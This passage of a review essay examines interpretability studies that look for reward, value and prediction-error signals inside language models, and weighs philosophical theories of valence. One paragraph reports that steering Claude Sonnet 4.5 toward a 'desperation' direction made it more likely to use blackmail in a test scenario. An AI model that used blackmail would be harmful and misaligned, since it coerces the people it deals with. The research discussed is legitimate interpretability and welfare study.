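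Because activations usually mix many kinds of information, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from features, few of which are active at a time. One feature, about halfway through Llama's 80 blocks of processing, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, so the error accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature. The feature's activity jumped when Llama received unexpected points or when a choice led to an unexpected fruit. Since the fruit earned nothing, the feature can't just represent the points received. But the jumps could reflect surprise, regardless of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. The feature's activity can't fall below zero, so to signal both kinds of error it would need an intermediate level that stands for no error, as the background firing rate does in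 dopamine neurons.

When the researchers set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like a temporal-difference learner. Removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make Llama behave less like such a learner. This is good evidence that Llama uses the first feature, though a control feature equally active during the game would have been more convincing, since the one they chose may have had little to do with the task.

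They also multiplied the error feature by −10, after which Llama's later activity matched both the errors and the action values less closely. We should expect this if later blocks use the feature to compute the action values. But the feature is never negative in normal operation, so making it strongly negative could have disrupted the later blocks in other ways.

None of these interventions shows a correction of the right sign and size. To test for one, the researchers could choose a round in which the points matched expectations and raise the feature, at that moment only, to the level it reaches after a better-than-expected result. If the feature represents an error, Llama should choose that round's action more often in later rounds. The effect could last without weight changes because a transformer can draw on activity from earlier positions in its text.

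In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 learning programs navigating a small grid. It predicted better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. The researchers found four features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the temporal-difference errors. Removing them made Llama's predictions much worse, while removing control features had little effect. But these errors belonged to the programs Llama was observing, so Llama might represent that a program had underestimated a move without having misjudged anything itself.

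### Success, value or error?

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reward affects a model's internal activity. They trained language models to move through a maze whose squares were emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and each receipt on the way brought a small penalty. They then compared activity just before moves to rulers with activity before other moves, and did the same for card indexes. The two resulting directions in activation space were nearly opposite, so they formed a single scale from failure to success.

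Steering one of the models towards failure made it repeatedly interrupt its reasoning to correct itself, assign a lower probability to its answers being right, and refuse more requests. Steering towards success had the opposite effects. Han reports in a summary of the work, *How's it going?*, that the results held when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, so they did not depend on the emoji's meanings. The directions also affected models with no maze training. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning used a scale the models already had, which they interpret as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals.

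Such an estimate need not be an error. The trained model had information about the neighbouring squares before it moved, so it presumably predicted that it would reach the ruler it had chosen. A signal that meant *better than expected* should have been weak by the time it got there, unless the signal was still responding to the ruler's coming into view. A reader asked whether the scale also tracked the total reward from a trip through the maze, but Han did not know.

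Another of their experiments suggests a way to tell whether the scale represents success or error. According to Williams, the researchers told the model whether its answers to maths problems were right and measured activity along the scale immediately afterwards. They could compare the effect of "That's right" after confident and hesitant answers. The effect should be similar if the scale represents success, but larger after hesitant answers if it represents error, because success was less expected.

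In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction with a different method. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as adding a dash, from replies of +1 or −1. In the next paragraph the assistant wrote after finding the rule, they compared activity before and after the point where the text met the rule. On 25 new rules, activity along the resulting direction correctly ranked a random pair of words, one from before that point and one from after, at least 95% of the time. This could partly reflect the words' position in the paragraph, but the direction also worked on difficult maths problems, where activity along it fell sharply just before the model, Qwen3-8B, changed its approach.

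When the researchers steered the model upwards along this direction, it backtracked less and more often agreed that its answer was likely to be correct. The steered model also said yes less often when asked whether its answer was incorrect, so the direction did not simply encourage agreement. The researchers also trained copies of the model to prefer certain words, and found that using a preferred word raised activity along the direction without any steering. Copies that had to use a preferred word in variable names wrote fewer comments in their code, as the model did when steered towards confidence. A variable's name does not affect whether the code works, so the direction arguably misrepresented how well the task was going.

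This is evidence that the model represents a value, like V in the reward learner, which can be false and affects behaviour. If the value falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the temporal-difference error is −0.5, ignoring reward and discounting. To represent this fall, the model would also need a state that holds the difference and a consumer that uses that state. It might instead backtrack whenever its current value is low. Researchers could test this by comparing a sudden fall to 0.3 with a value that has been at 0.3 for some time. If only the current value matters, the model should be equally likely to backtrack in both cases.

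### Decoding and steering preferences

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, decoded how much models reported liking past conversations. As Williams describes the study, they put pairs of conversations into a model's prompt as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They used the answers to give each conversation a utility, a number that is higher for conversations the model preferred. In twelve models, linear probes predicted the preferences from internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% accuracy of predictions from the utilities.

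The researchers did not intervene on the direction they had decoded. They did give models a way to end conversations, and some models used it more when utility was low. Williams points out that the models may have judged some topics inappropriate, which could have produced both the low utility and the decision to stop. Even if the decoded state influences such decisions, utility is different from error, because a conversation with a utility of 0.5 could have been better or worse than the model expected.

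Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further by steering the model along the direction they found. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and estimated each task's utility from these choices. A probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the tasks' utilities at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics left out of its training.

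Their controls show how to separate an evaluation from a description. The probe normally scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 higher. The researchers also trained a second probe on activity from a separate network that encodes the content of text, and it still scored harmless tasks 1.01 higher. So the words of the conversation alone do not seem to explain the reversal.

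The researchers steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to its activity on the text of one task and subtracting it on the text of the other. Over the range they tested, this moved the chance of Gemma choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, whereas steering along a random direction had no effect. But ablating the preference direction left Gemma's choices unchanged in 98–99% of pairs. Ablating random directions changed more choices, leaving about 75% to 96% unchanged.

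Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma spreads the information behind its choices over many directions, so it can still choose when one is removed. Removing random directions had larger effects, which is hard to reconcile with another explanation they consider, that removing any single direction is too small a change to matter. They also removed the direction from recorded activity and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well for familiar topics but much worse for unfamiliar ones, so the remaining information about preferences was less general.

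Gemma made the choices in this study before doing either task, so there was no outcome to compare with a prediction. The preference direction therefore looks more like the estimates a rat uses to choose a lever than like the prediction error δ.

### How interventions can mislead

Steering can make a state look like an error signal when it represents something else. Suppose the reward learner's estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1, and a researcher lowers the copy of the estimate that enters the subtraction to 0.3. The error rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the update becomes larger. Raising the copy of the reward to 1.2 would have the same effect. In both cases, the researcher changes the learning by steering an input to the error rather than the error itself, so the separation tests must come before the intervention.

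Strong steering can also produce activity that would never occur naturally. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's answers became less coherent when they steered beyond their reported range, which they had chosen partly after seeing the results. One alternative is patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. Gilg and colleagues recorded Gemma's activity at the end of a prompt that offered two tasks, then copied it into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. In one set of tests, this reversed Gemma's choice 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, copying the original activity still reversed the choice 31% of the time. So the activity seems to have meant partly *choose this task* and partly *choose whichever task is in this position*. Someone who had tested only the original pairs could have given the activity too specific a content.

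If steering has no effect, the state may still carry the information, and another part of the model may use it. A probe on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model than Gemma, decoded preferences with a correlation of 0.95, better than the probe on Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changed the model's choices. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and the model routes different inputs through different sets of units, which may make it harder to steer.

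A signal may also lack a consumer. Ward, Lin and colleagues used activity in a base model to find a direction for backtracking. Steering along this direction caused backtracking in a version of the model trained in step-by-step reasoning, but not in the base model, which lacked that training. The training had apparently given the later model a use for a direction that the base model already had.

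Ablation can miss a signal that has a backup. If the reward learner had two circuits for δ and switched to the second when the first failed, removing either one would leave its learning unchanged, even though it had been using the first. Ablation can also do general damage, so a fall in performance does not prove that the removed direction carried the relevant information.

Setting an error signal to zero causes a further problem because zero can have content. In the reward learner, a δ of zero represents that the reward matched the estimate, so setting δ to zero doesn't remove the signal's content. In Thomas's program, where a state of 0.2 stands for no error, a state of 0 means an error of −0.2. Setting the state to 0 would therefore lower the estimate on every trial, and the researcher might think they had only switched the signal off. It is safer to set the state to several values and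 check that the estimate changes in proportion.

### Could the state teach the model?

Williams has a more general objection to reading these states as learning signals. A learning signal would register an outcome and then change a stored value or a policy (a tendency to act in certain ways), and none of the studies Williams assesses shows this. In Han and colleagues' maze, the training program used the reward to change the weights directly, so no state inside the model had to register it. Williams thinks Gilg and colleagues have the strongest evidence for a state that compares the value of options at the moment of choice, which is different from learning from an outcome. Demircan and colleagues come closer, because removing their feature made Llama worse at learning from its prompt, but they did not show that activating the feature could teach Llama anything.

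Williams proposes testing this directly. A model with no maze training would explore Han and colleagues' maze without rewards or comments on its moves. After each move, the experimenters would steer it along the success-failure scale, strongly upwards for a ruler, strongly downwards for a card index and slightly downwards for a receipt. They would then stop steering, because it might affect the next move directly, and see whether the model sought rulers and avoided card indexes more than a model they had never steered. Steering with the same strength in random directions would show whether any disturbance could have the same effect.

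In a second phase, the experimenters would reverse the pushes, upwards for card indexes and downwards for rulers. If the model had learned from the earlier pushes, its preferences should reverse too. Williams also suggests a test in which researchers hold the state constant or ablate it while a model receives ordinary written feedback. If the state is necessary for learning from feedback, the model should learn less.

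Success in the maze would show that the state can drive learning, but the state could still be a reward rather than an error. Repeating the push would distinguish the two. Suppose the model learns like the reward learner, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the experimenters apply a push of 1 at every ruler. If the push acts as a reward, the model's estimate for rulers will level off at 1. If it acts as an error, the estimate will keep rising by 0.1 each time, as in Redish's model of addiction.

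Halving the pushes would settle whether the model treats them as rewards or as errors, but reversing them would not, because a downward push lowers the estimate in both cases. If the estimate is 1 and the next push is 0.5, a model that treats the push as a reward should lower its estimate to 0.95, because the push is smaller than the estimate, while a model that treats it as an error should raise its estimate to 1.05. The experimenters could detect the difference by offering the model a choice between a ruler and another square that it had valued equally before the change.

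## What theories of valence require of error signals

Most theories of valence do not identify it with an error signal. Even if Williams's maze experiment showed that a push along a language model's success-failure scale works as an error rather than a reward, whether anything is pleasant or unpleasant for the model would still depend on what valence is.

Feeling good or bad depends on consciousness as well as valence. Carruthers argues that valence can be unconscious. Someone proofreading an article reads the word "island", which activates unconscious memories of a Caribbean holiday. Their positive valence attracts attention until the memories become conscious. If this is right, a system could represent something as good without feeling anything.

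### Good and bad, more and less

According to evaluativism, a pleasant state represents something as good and an unpleasant state represents something as bad. David Bain defends this view for pain. On his account, when you twist your ankle, one part of the experience represents damage to the ankle, or a risk of damage, and the unpleasant part represents that condition as bad. Carruthers extends the view to all valenced states, including emotions and moods. He takes valence to be a graded representation of adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps or harms an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. An animal can represent this value without a concept of goodness, just as it can sense that one group is larger than another without concepts of number.

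Carruthers argues on teleosemantic grounds that valence represents adaptive value. Valence guides choice and learning usefully because it carries information about adaptive value, and on theories such as Shea's, that is why it represents it. Error signals come later in the process. If you eat an apple and it is more pleasant than you expected, an error signal raises the value you have stored for apples. In the reward learner's terms, valence corresponds to the registered reward, not to δ. A δ of 0.5 could follow an apple worth 1 when you expected 0.5, or a nasty one worth −0.5 when you expected −1. To be valence on this theory, δ would have to represent how good the apple is, but it represents only how the apple compares with the estimate.

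Emotion Researcher's *Valence* describes a case that presents a problem for evaluativism. When you eat a hot pepper, the burning is unpleasant enough to send you running for milk, although you know the pepper has done no damage. Carruthers deals with similar cases by separating valence from judgement. Your mouth can seem to be in a bad state even when you know it is unharmed, just as one line can still look longer than another after you have measured both and found them equal.

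Imperativists hold that valence has the content of a command, not a description. *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina 2026) gives the content of a backache, on Manolo Martínez's world-directed version, as "Get less of this bodily damage in the back!" Colin Klein also treats pain as a command about the body, but Carruthers points out that Klein's 2015 book applies this to the sensory part of pain and offers no theory of its unpleasantness. Shea finds a command in δ, but it is to revise an estimate and is not about the world. In an actor-critic system, δ also makes the rewarded action more likely, which is closer to *do more of that*. But this change takes effect only when the situation comes up again, whereas a backache calls for a response now.

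On the experience-directed version, which Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend, the command is about the experience itself. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, describes a pleasant experience as commanding its subject to get more of that experience, and an unpleasant one as commanding less. An error signal would therefore have to refer to itself, or to an experience it belongs to, but Shea's δ refers to a different representation, the estimate. The sign of δ also doesn't match the distinction between commanding more and commanding less. With steady rewards of 1, a δ of 0.5 leads to a δ of 0.45 on the next trial. With no rewards, a δ of −0.5 leads to one of −0.45. The update step shrinks positive and negative errors alike, so if δ's effects on later errors gave it a command about itself, that command would always be for less of itself.

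Martínez and Barlassina suggest a test for whether a state's content is indicative (a description) or imperative (a command). The content is probably indicative if the state reduces uncertainty about the world more than about behaviour, as the sight of a tree does, and probably imperative if it does the reverse, as a motor instruction does. They argue that valence is much more informative about behaviour than about the world. In the reward learner, δ removes all uncertainty about both the gap and the revision, so by this test its content is both indicative and imperative, as Shea's theory also implies. But if we count only bodily movements as behaviour, δ reveals little about what the animal will do next.

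Carruthers, defending evaluativism, replies that the brain areas most closely tied to valence are not the ones that plan actions. He adds that people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident, which is odd if their distress is a command to have less of the experience. Neither side requires valence to represent an error.

Murat Aydede and Matthew Fulkerson reject the assumption that valence is a matter of content. As Williams describes their position, valenced states differ from others in their functional role, and they don't represent anything by being pleasant or unpleasant. An error signal's valence would then depend on what the signal does, whether or not it can be true or false. This could help with Swampman. If the role depends only on present causes and effects, he could find a burn unpleasant in his first minute, even though his error signals don't yet represent anything.

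### Is valence a prediction error?

Berg's identification of valence with prediction error is bolder than any of these, because it also denies any gap between the computation and the feeling. Berg argues that a learner needs to know the direction of an error as well as its size. A loss of 0.3 does not by itself indicate whether to raise or lower a weight. Learning therefore requires a signed quantity, and valence is also signed, graded and directed at goals. Berg concludes that they are identical, as heat and molecular motion are. On this view a thermostat feels nothing, because it never changes its own rule. Thomas suggests more cautiously that if learning programs have experiences at all, and if the temporal-difference error does for them what dopamine does for us, then a positive error might feel to them somewhat as a rise in dopamine feels to us.

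The averaging machine is a problem for Berg's premise because it learns without any state that holds a signed error. Berg could say that the error is present anyway, since the estimate moves up or down. But then it is unclear which of the machine's states is identical to the feeling. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) similarly points out that learners that use a model of their surroundings typically do not define a temporal-difference error, although it is still possible to calculate one.

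The more familiar objection to equating valence with the prediction error δ is that things can be bad without being worse than expected. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts a painful shock, which we score as −10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, δ is −9 when the tone sounds and 0 when the shock arrives. If valence were δ, the tone would feel very bad and the shock would not hurt. If the shock were weaker than usual and scored −6, δ would be +4 when it arrived, so the shock would feel good.

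| Expected | Received | δ | The outcome itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 0 | Bad |
| −10 | −6 | +4 | Bad |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Good |
| 10 | 6 | −4 | Good |

A defender can say that −6 is bad only because of where we put zero. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) discusses adding a large constant to every reward. If we add 12, the shocks score 2 and 6, and δ is still 4. As long as the agent cannot end the task early, it will learn the same behaviour. Nothing in the learning makes −6 bad, but the zero of δ is not arbitrary, because that is where the estimate stops changing. This reply is good for a program whose rewards are just numbers, but weaker for an animal, because a shock can injure an animal whatever it expected, and animals evolved pain for that reason. The reply also implies that a fully predicted shock has no valence.

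Berg accepts that a fully expected penalty feels bad and says this is because it thwarts a goal. If the goal is no shock, which scores 0, the errors relative to the goal are −10 and −6. These match the feelings better, but the formula Berg gives for reinforcement learning computes error differently, by subtracting an expectation. Errors relative to the goal also would not teach the animal what to expect. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of −6 would move the estimate from −10 to −10.6, whereas δ moves it to −9.6, closer to the shock the animal received.

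A revised version of Berg's claim might hold, because an error relative to a goal could still teach the animal to avoid whatever led to the shock. In this version, the reward is itself an error signal because it measures how far the outcome falls short of a fixed target. The brain then computes δ, a second error, from the reward, and valence belongs to the reward. This is close to Carruthers's account of the order of events, though he doesn't think computing the reward is enough for feeling.

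Expectations can also affect pain in the opposite direction from δ. Berg describes an experiment by Bingel and colleagues in which people received the same heat and the same concentration of remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. Positive expectations doubled the drug's pain relief, and negative expectations eliminated it. Berg counts this as some of the best evidence for the identity, because only the expectation changed. But if the feeling were the outcome minus the expectation, people who expected relief should have found the same pain more disappointing. Berg suggests that expectations set the reference points against which the brain assesses its input. A simpler explanation seems to be that they change how much pain the brain registers in the first place.

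The most plausible reply drops the identity claim but keeps a role for error. The animal that gets the weaker shock is in pain and also relieved that the shock was not worse. Daswani (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separates the two by defining pleasure as the reward and happiness as the temporal-difference error. The weaker shock then has a pleasure of −6 and a happiness of +4. Daswani treats consciousness as a separate topic and does not claim that such an agent feels either.

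### Prediction errors and reported happiness

There is good evidence that prediction errors affect how happy people say they are. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people as they made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. In one choice, they could take nothing or gamble on winning 65p or losing 36p. The gamble's average value is 14.5p, so a win produces a prediction error of +50.5p and a loss produces one of −50.5p. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment.

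The researchers fitted the ratings with the formula

happiness = w₀ + w₁C + w₂E + w₃P

where C is a running total of the certain rewards a person chose, E of the average values of the gambles they chose, and P of the prediction errors from those gambles. The weights w differ from person to person. Recent trials count for more, and on average an event lost 39% of its influence with each further trial, so a reward from five trials earlier had only 8% of the effect of one just received. All three kinds of event raised happiness, and prediction errors had a larger weight than the gambles' average values. On average the formula explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. People's earnings grew during the experiment, but their happiness did not.

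A reward could raise happiness simply because people like money, so Rutledge and colleagues separated the two parts of the error in a further experiment with 21 people. Happiness rose with the size of the reward and fell with the amount expected when the outcome appeared. The main pattern held among 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a preregistered repeat in 2021 mostly confirmed the results. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports causal evidence that a drug that boosts dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness.

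Some errors seem to matter more for valence than others. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people chose repeatedly between two cars to win points. The size of each reward was unrelated to the chance of winning, so only errors about that chance were useful for learning. Happiness varied with those errors but not with the size of the rewards.

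It is unclear how far these findings support Berg, who cites the 2014 study, because guaranteed rewards raised happiness even though the formula assigns them no prediction error. Berg could answer that being offered a guaranteed reward may itself be better than expected, and Rutledge and colleagues say that temporal-difference errors are closely related to all three of their quantities. But the ratings were about happiness in general and reflected several trials at once, so they are better evidence about mood than about how pleasant a particular win was. Mood and error may also have different vehicles, since if mood is a running total of errors, something has to store the total after each δ has ended. Activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes predicted later ratings. When people were asked how happy they were, their answers no longer correlated with activity there,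 but did correlate with activity in the right anterior insula.

### Feeling better as errors fall

On another family of accounts, valence depends on how an error is changing. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define it as

valence = −dF/dt

where F is free energy, a measure of how badly a system's model fits its sensory input, and dF/dt is the rate at which F rises. Under simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. So valence is positive while errors fall, negative while they rise, and zero while they stay the same.

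Joffily and Coricelli also distinguish emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent is hopeful if its free energy falls faster and faster, and happy if it falls more and more slowly. When free energy rises, the corresponding states are fear and unhappiness. If we use the size of the error in place of free energy, the reward learner counts as happy, since its errors of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405 fall by 0.05 and then by 0.045.

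In their theory, the function of valence is to set the speed of learning. They simulated an agent that estimated a slot machine's chance of paying out over 320 trials. The chance was 0.5 at first, then alternated between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 trials, and finally returned to 0.5. When free energy rose, the agent became less certain of its estimate and so learned faster, and the reverse happened when free energy fell. It adapted to the changes much like a more complex agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was.

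Joffily and Coricelli say that their agent does not estimate valence, and that valence can exist without being explicitly represented. This is true in the sense that the agent does not infer valence as it infers hidden facts. But to use valence, the simulated agent has to compare its present free energy with the previous value, which requires a memory of that value and a mechanism that responds to the difference. On a consumer-based theory, that difference is a good candidate for a representation of the rate of change, and it can be false. Suppose the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, but a fault has changed the stored 0.5 to 0.4. The comparison now indicates a rise of 0.05, and the agent speeds up its learning when it should slow down. The simple reward learner has no such memory. Accounts that define valence as the rate compared with an expected rate also require the agent to store the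 expected rate.

*How mood tunes prediction* also links valence to changes in free energy, but states that it does not use "error" in a semantic sense. On this account, a mismatch can matter to an animal without representing anything truly or falsely, so not all of these theories require errors to be represented.

Steady pain is as much a problem for a theory based on the rate of change of error as it was for δ. If the error is large but constant, valence is zero, and Joffily and Coricelli accept that a neutral state may involve a high level of surprise. They can reply that each level of the brain's model has its own valence, so error may be rising at one level while it is steady at another. Their model also includes a constant for mood, which could be negative throughout a long illness, but they choose its value themselves rather than deriving it from the errors. A windfall poses the opposite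 problem, because unexpected money is pleasant even though it at first increases the mismatch between prediction and input.

### What a valenced state has to do

Butlin sets aside the dispute between evaluativists and imperativists and asks what any valenced experience must be like. The input condition is that the experience tracks how good or bad something is, such as an action, a situation or an object. The output condition is that it motivates a response that amounts to an evaluation of that thing. Such responses include continuing an action, avoiding a situation, backing away from a snake, and learning to do these things in future. Turning left at a junction out of habit does not count, because it involves no stance towards the junction. Butlin adds tentatively that valenced experiences feed into further thought instead of causing actions directly. He treats consciousness as a separate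 requirement.

In an actor-critic system, δ fits the output condition well, because it makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. It fits the input condition less well, because it tracks whether the outcome was better than expected, not whether it was good. After the weaker shock, for example, δ is +4 although the shock is bad. The registered reward does track how good the outcome was, but it changes later behaviour only through δ. Butlin allows a valenced experience to work by causing a learning update, so the reward may be the better candidate.

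Some people think that only living things, which have to maintain themselves, have interests that make things good or bad for them. Butlin replies that animals have valenced experiences about events such as reproduction, which do not maintain the animal, and that a machine could copy the internal processes behind these experiences.

Williams proposes several markers of valence, which are also meant to apply whether or not a state is conscious. One is that pleasure motivates us to get more of something and displeasure motivates us to get less. That something may be the feeling itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. To test for this in a language model, Williams suggests giving it three unexplained buttons. One would steer its activity up the supposed valence scale, one would steer it down, and one would do nothing. A model with valence should come to prefer the first button,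 and more strongly if it starts low on the scale.

The simple reward learner would pass half of this test. If a button sets δ to 0.5, the learner's estimate for that button rises and it presses the button more, much as rats press levers for dopamine stimulation. So a preference for the button would not distinguish valence from an error signal, but the effect of the starting state might. A person in pain wants a painkiller more than a comfortable person does, whereas a negative δ at the start would not make the reward learner more likely to press the button, because it chooses by its stored estimates.

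Another marker is that valence may serve as a common currency, a single scale on which an agent can compare food with rest or safety. The agent could use this currency to make decisions or to learn. A dopamine signal that responds to food, water and warmth on the same scale is a candidate for a currency used in learning. But Williams considers a common currency weak evidence of valence, because a cool-headed chess player can keep track of who is winning without feeling pleased or upset. He also lists effects on thinking, such as a tendency to interpret ambiguous things negatively when in a bad mood, but none of the three studies he examines most closely tested for them.

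### Whose feeling is it?

The remaining marker is ownership, which Williams calls "mineness". Being sad differs from believing that a friend is sad and from playing a sad character. A study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), which Williams discusses in detail, shows why this distinction matters for language models.

The researchers gave the model short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity on its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions, which gave a direction in activation space. The main dimension along which these directions varied correlated with people's ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are (correlation 0.81). Steering the model along the desperation direction made it more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario. Steering it towards either happiness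 or sadness made blackmail less likely, so negative valence alone does not explain the effect.

The model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. It used both sets in the same way whether the speaker was the assistant, the user or a character in a story, and the researchers found no significant representations reserved for the assistant's own emotions. They interpret the results as showing that the model represents emotion concepts that influence its behaviour, but not that it feels emotions as people do.

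Williams grants that this does not rule out valence. Human brains probably also use some of the same machinery for their own emotions and other people's, and the model might mark an emotion as its own somewhere else, for instance in a later mechanism that uses the representation. But beliefs about the emotions of whoever is speaking would explain the findings at least as well. Williams suggests steering a model from one character to another, say from a philosopher to an estate agent. If its apparent enjoyment of abstract debate fades, that favours the view that the model is playing a part. Other philosophers would say that any feelings belong to the character.

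A rat's δ can correct only the rat's own estimates, because it reaches only the rat's own synapses, so nothing has to label it as the rat's. But an error signal in a language model may concern someone else's mistakes, as the features from Llama's grid task did. To show that an error belongs to the model, researchers would have to find a mechanism that uses the signal to correct the model's own expectations and does not act on errors made by others.
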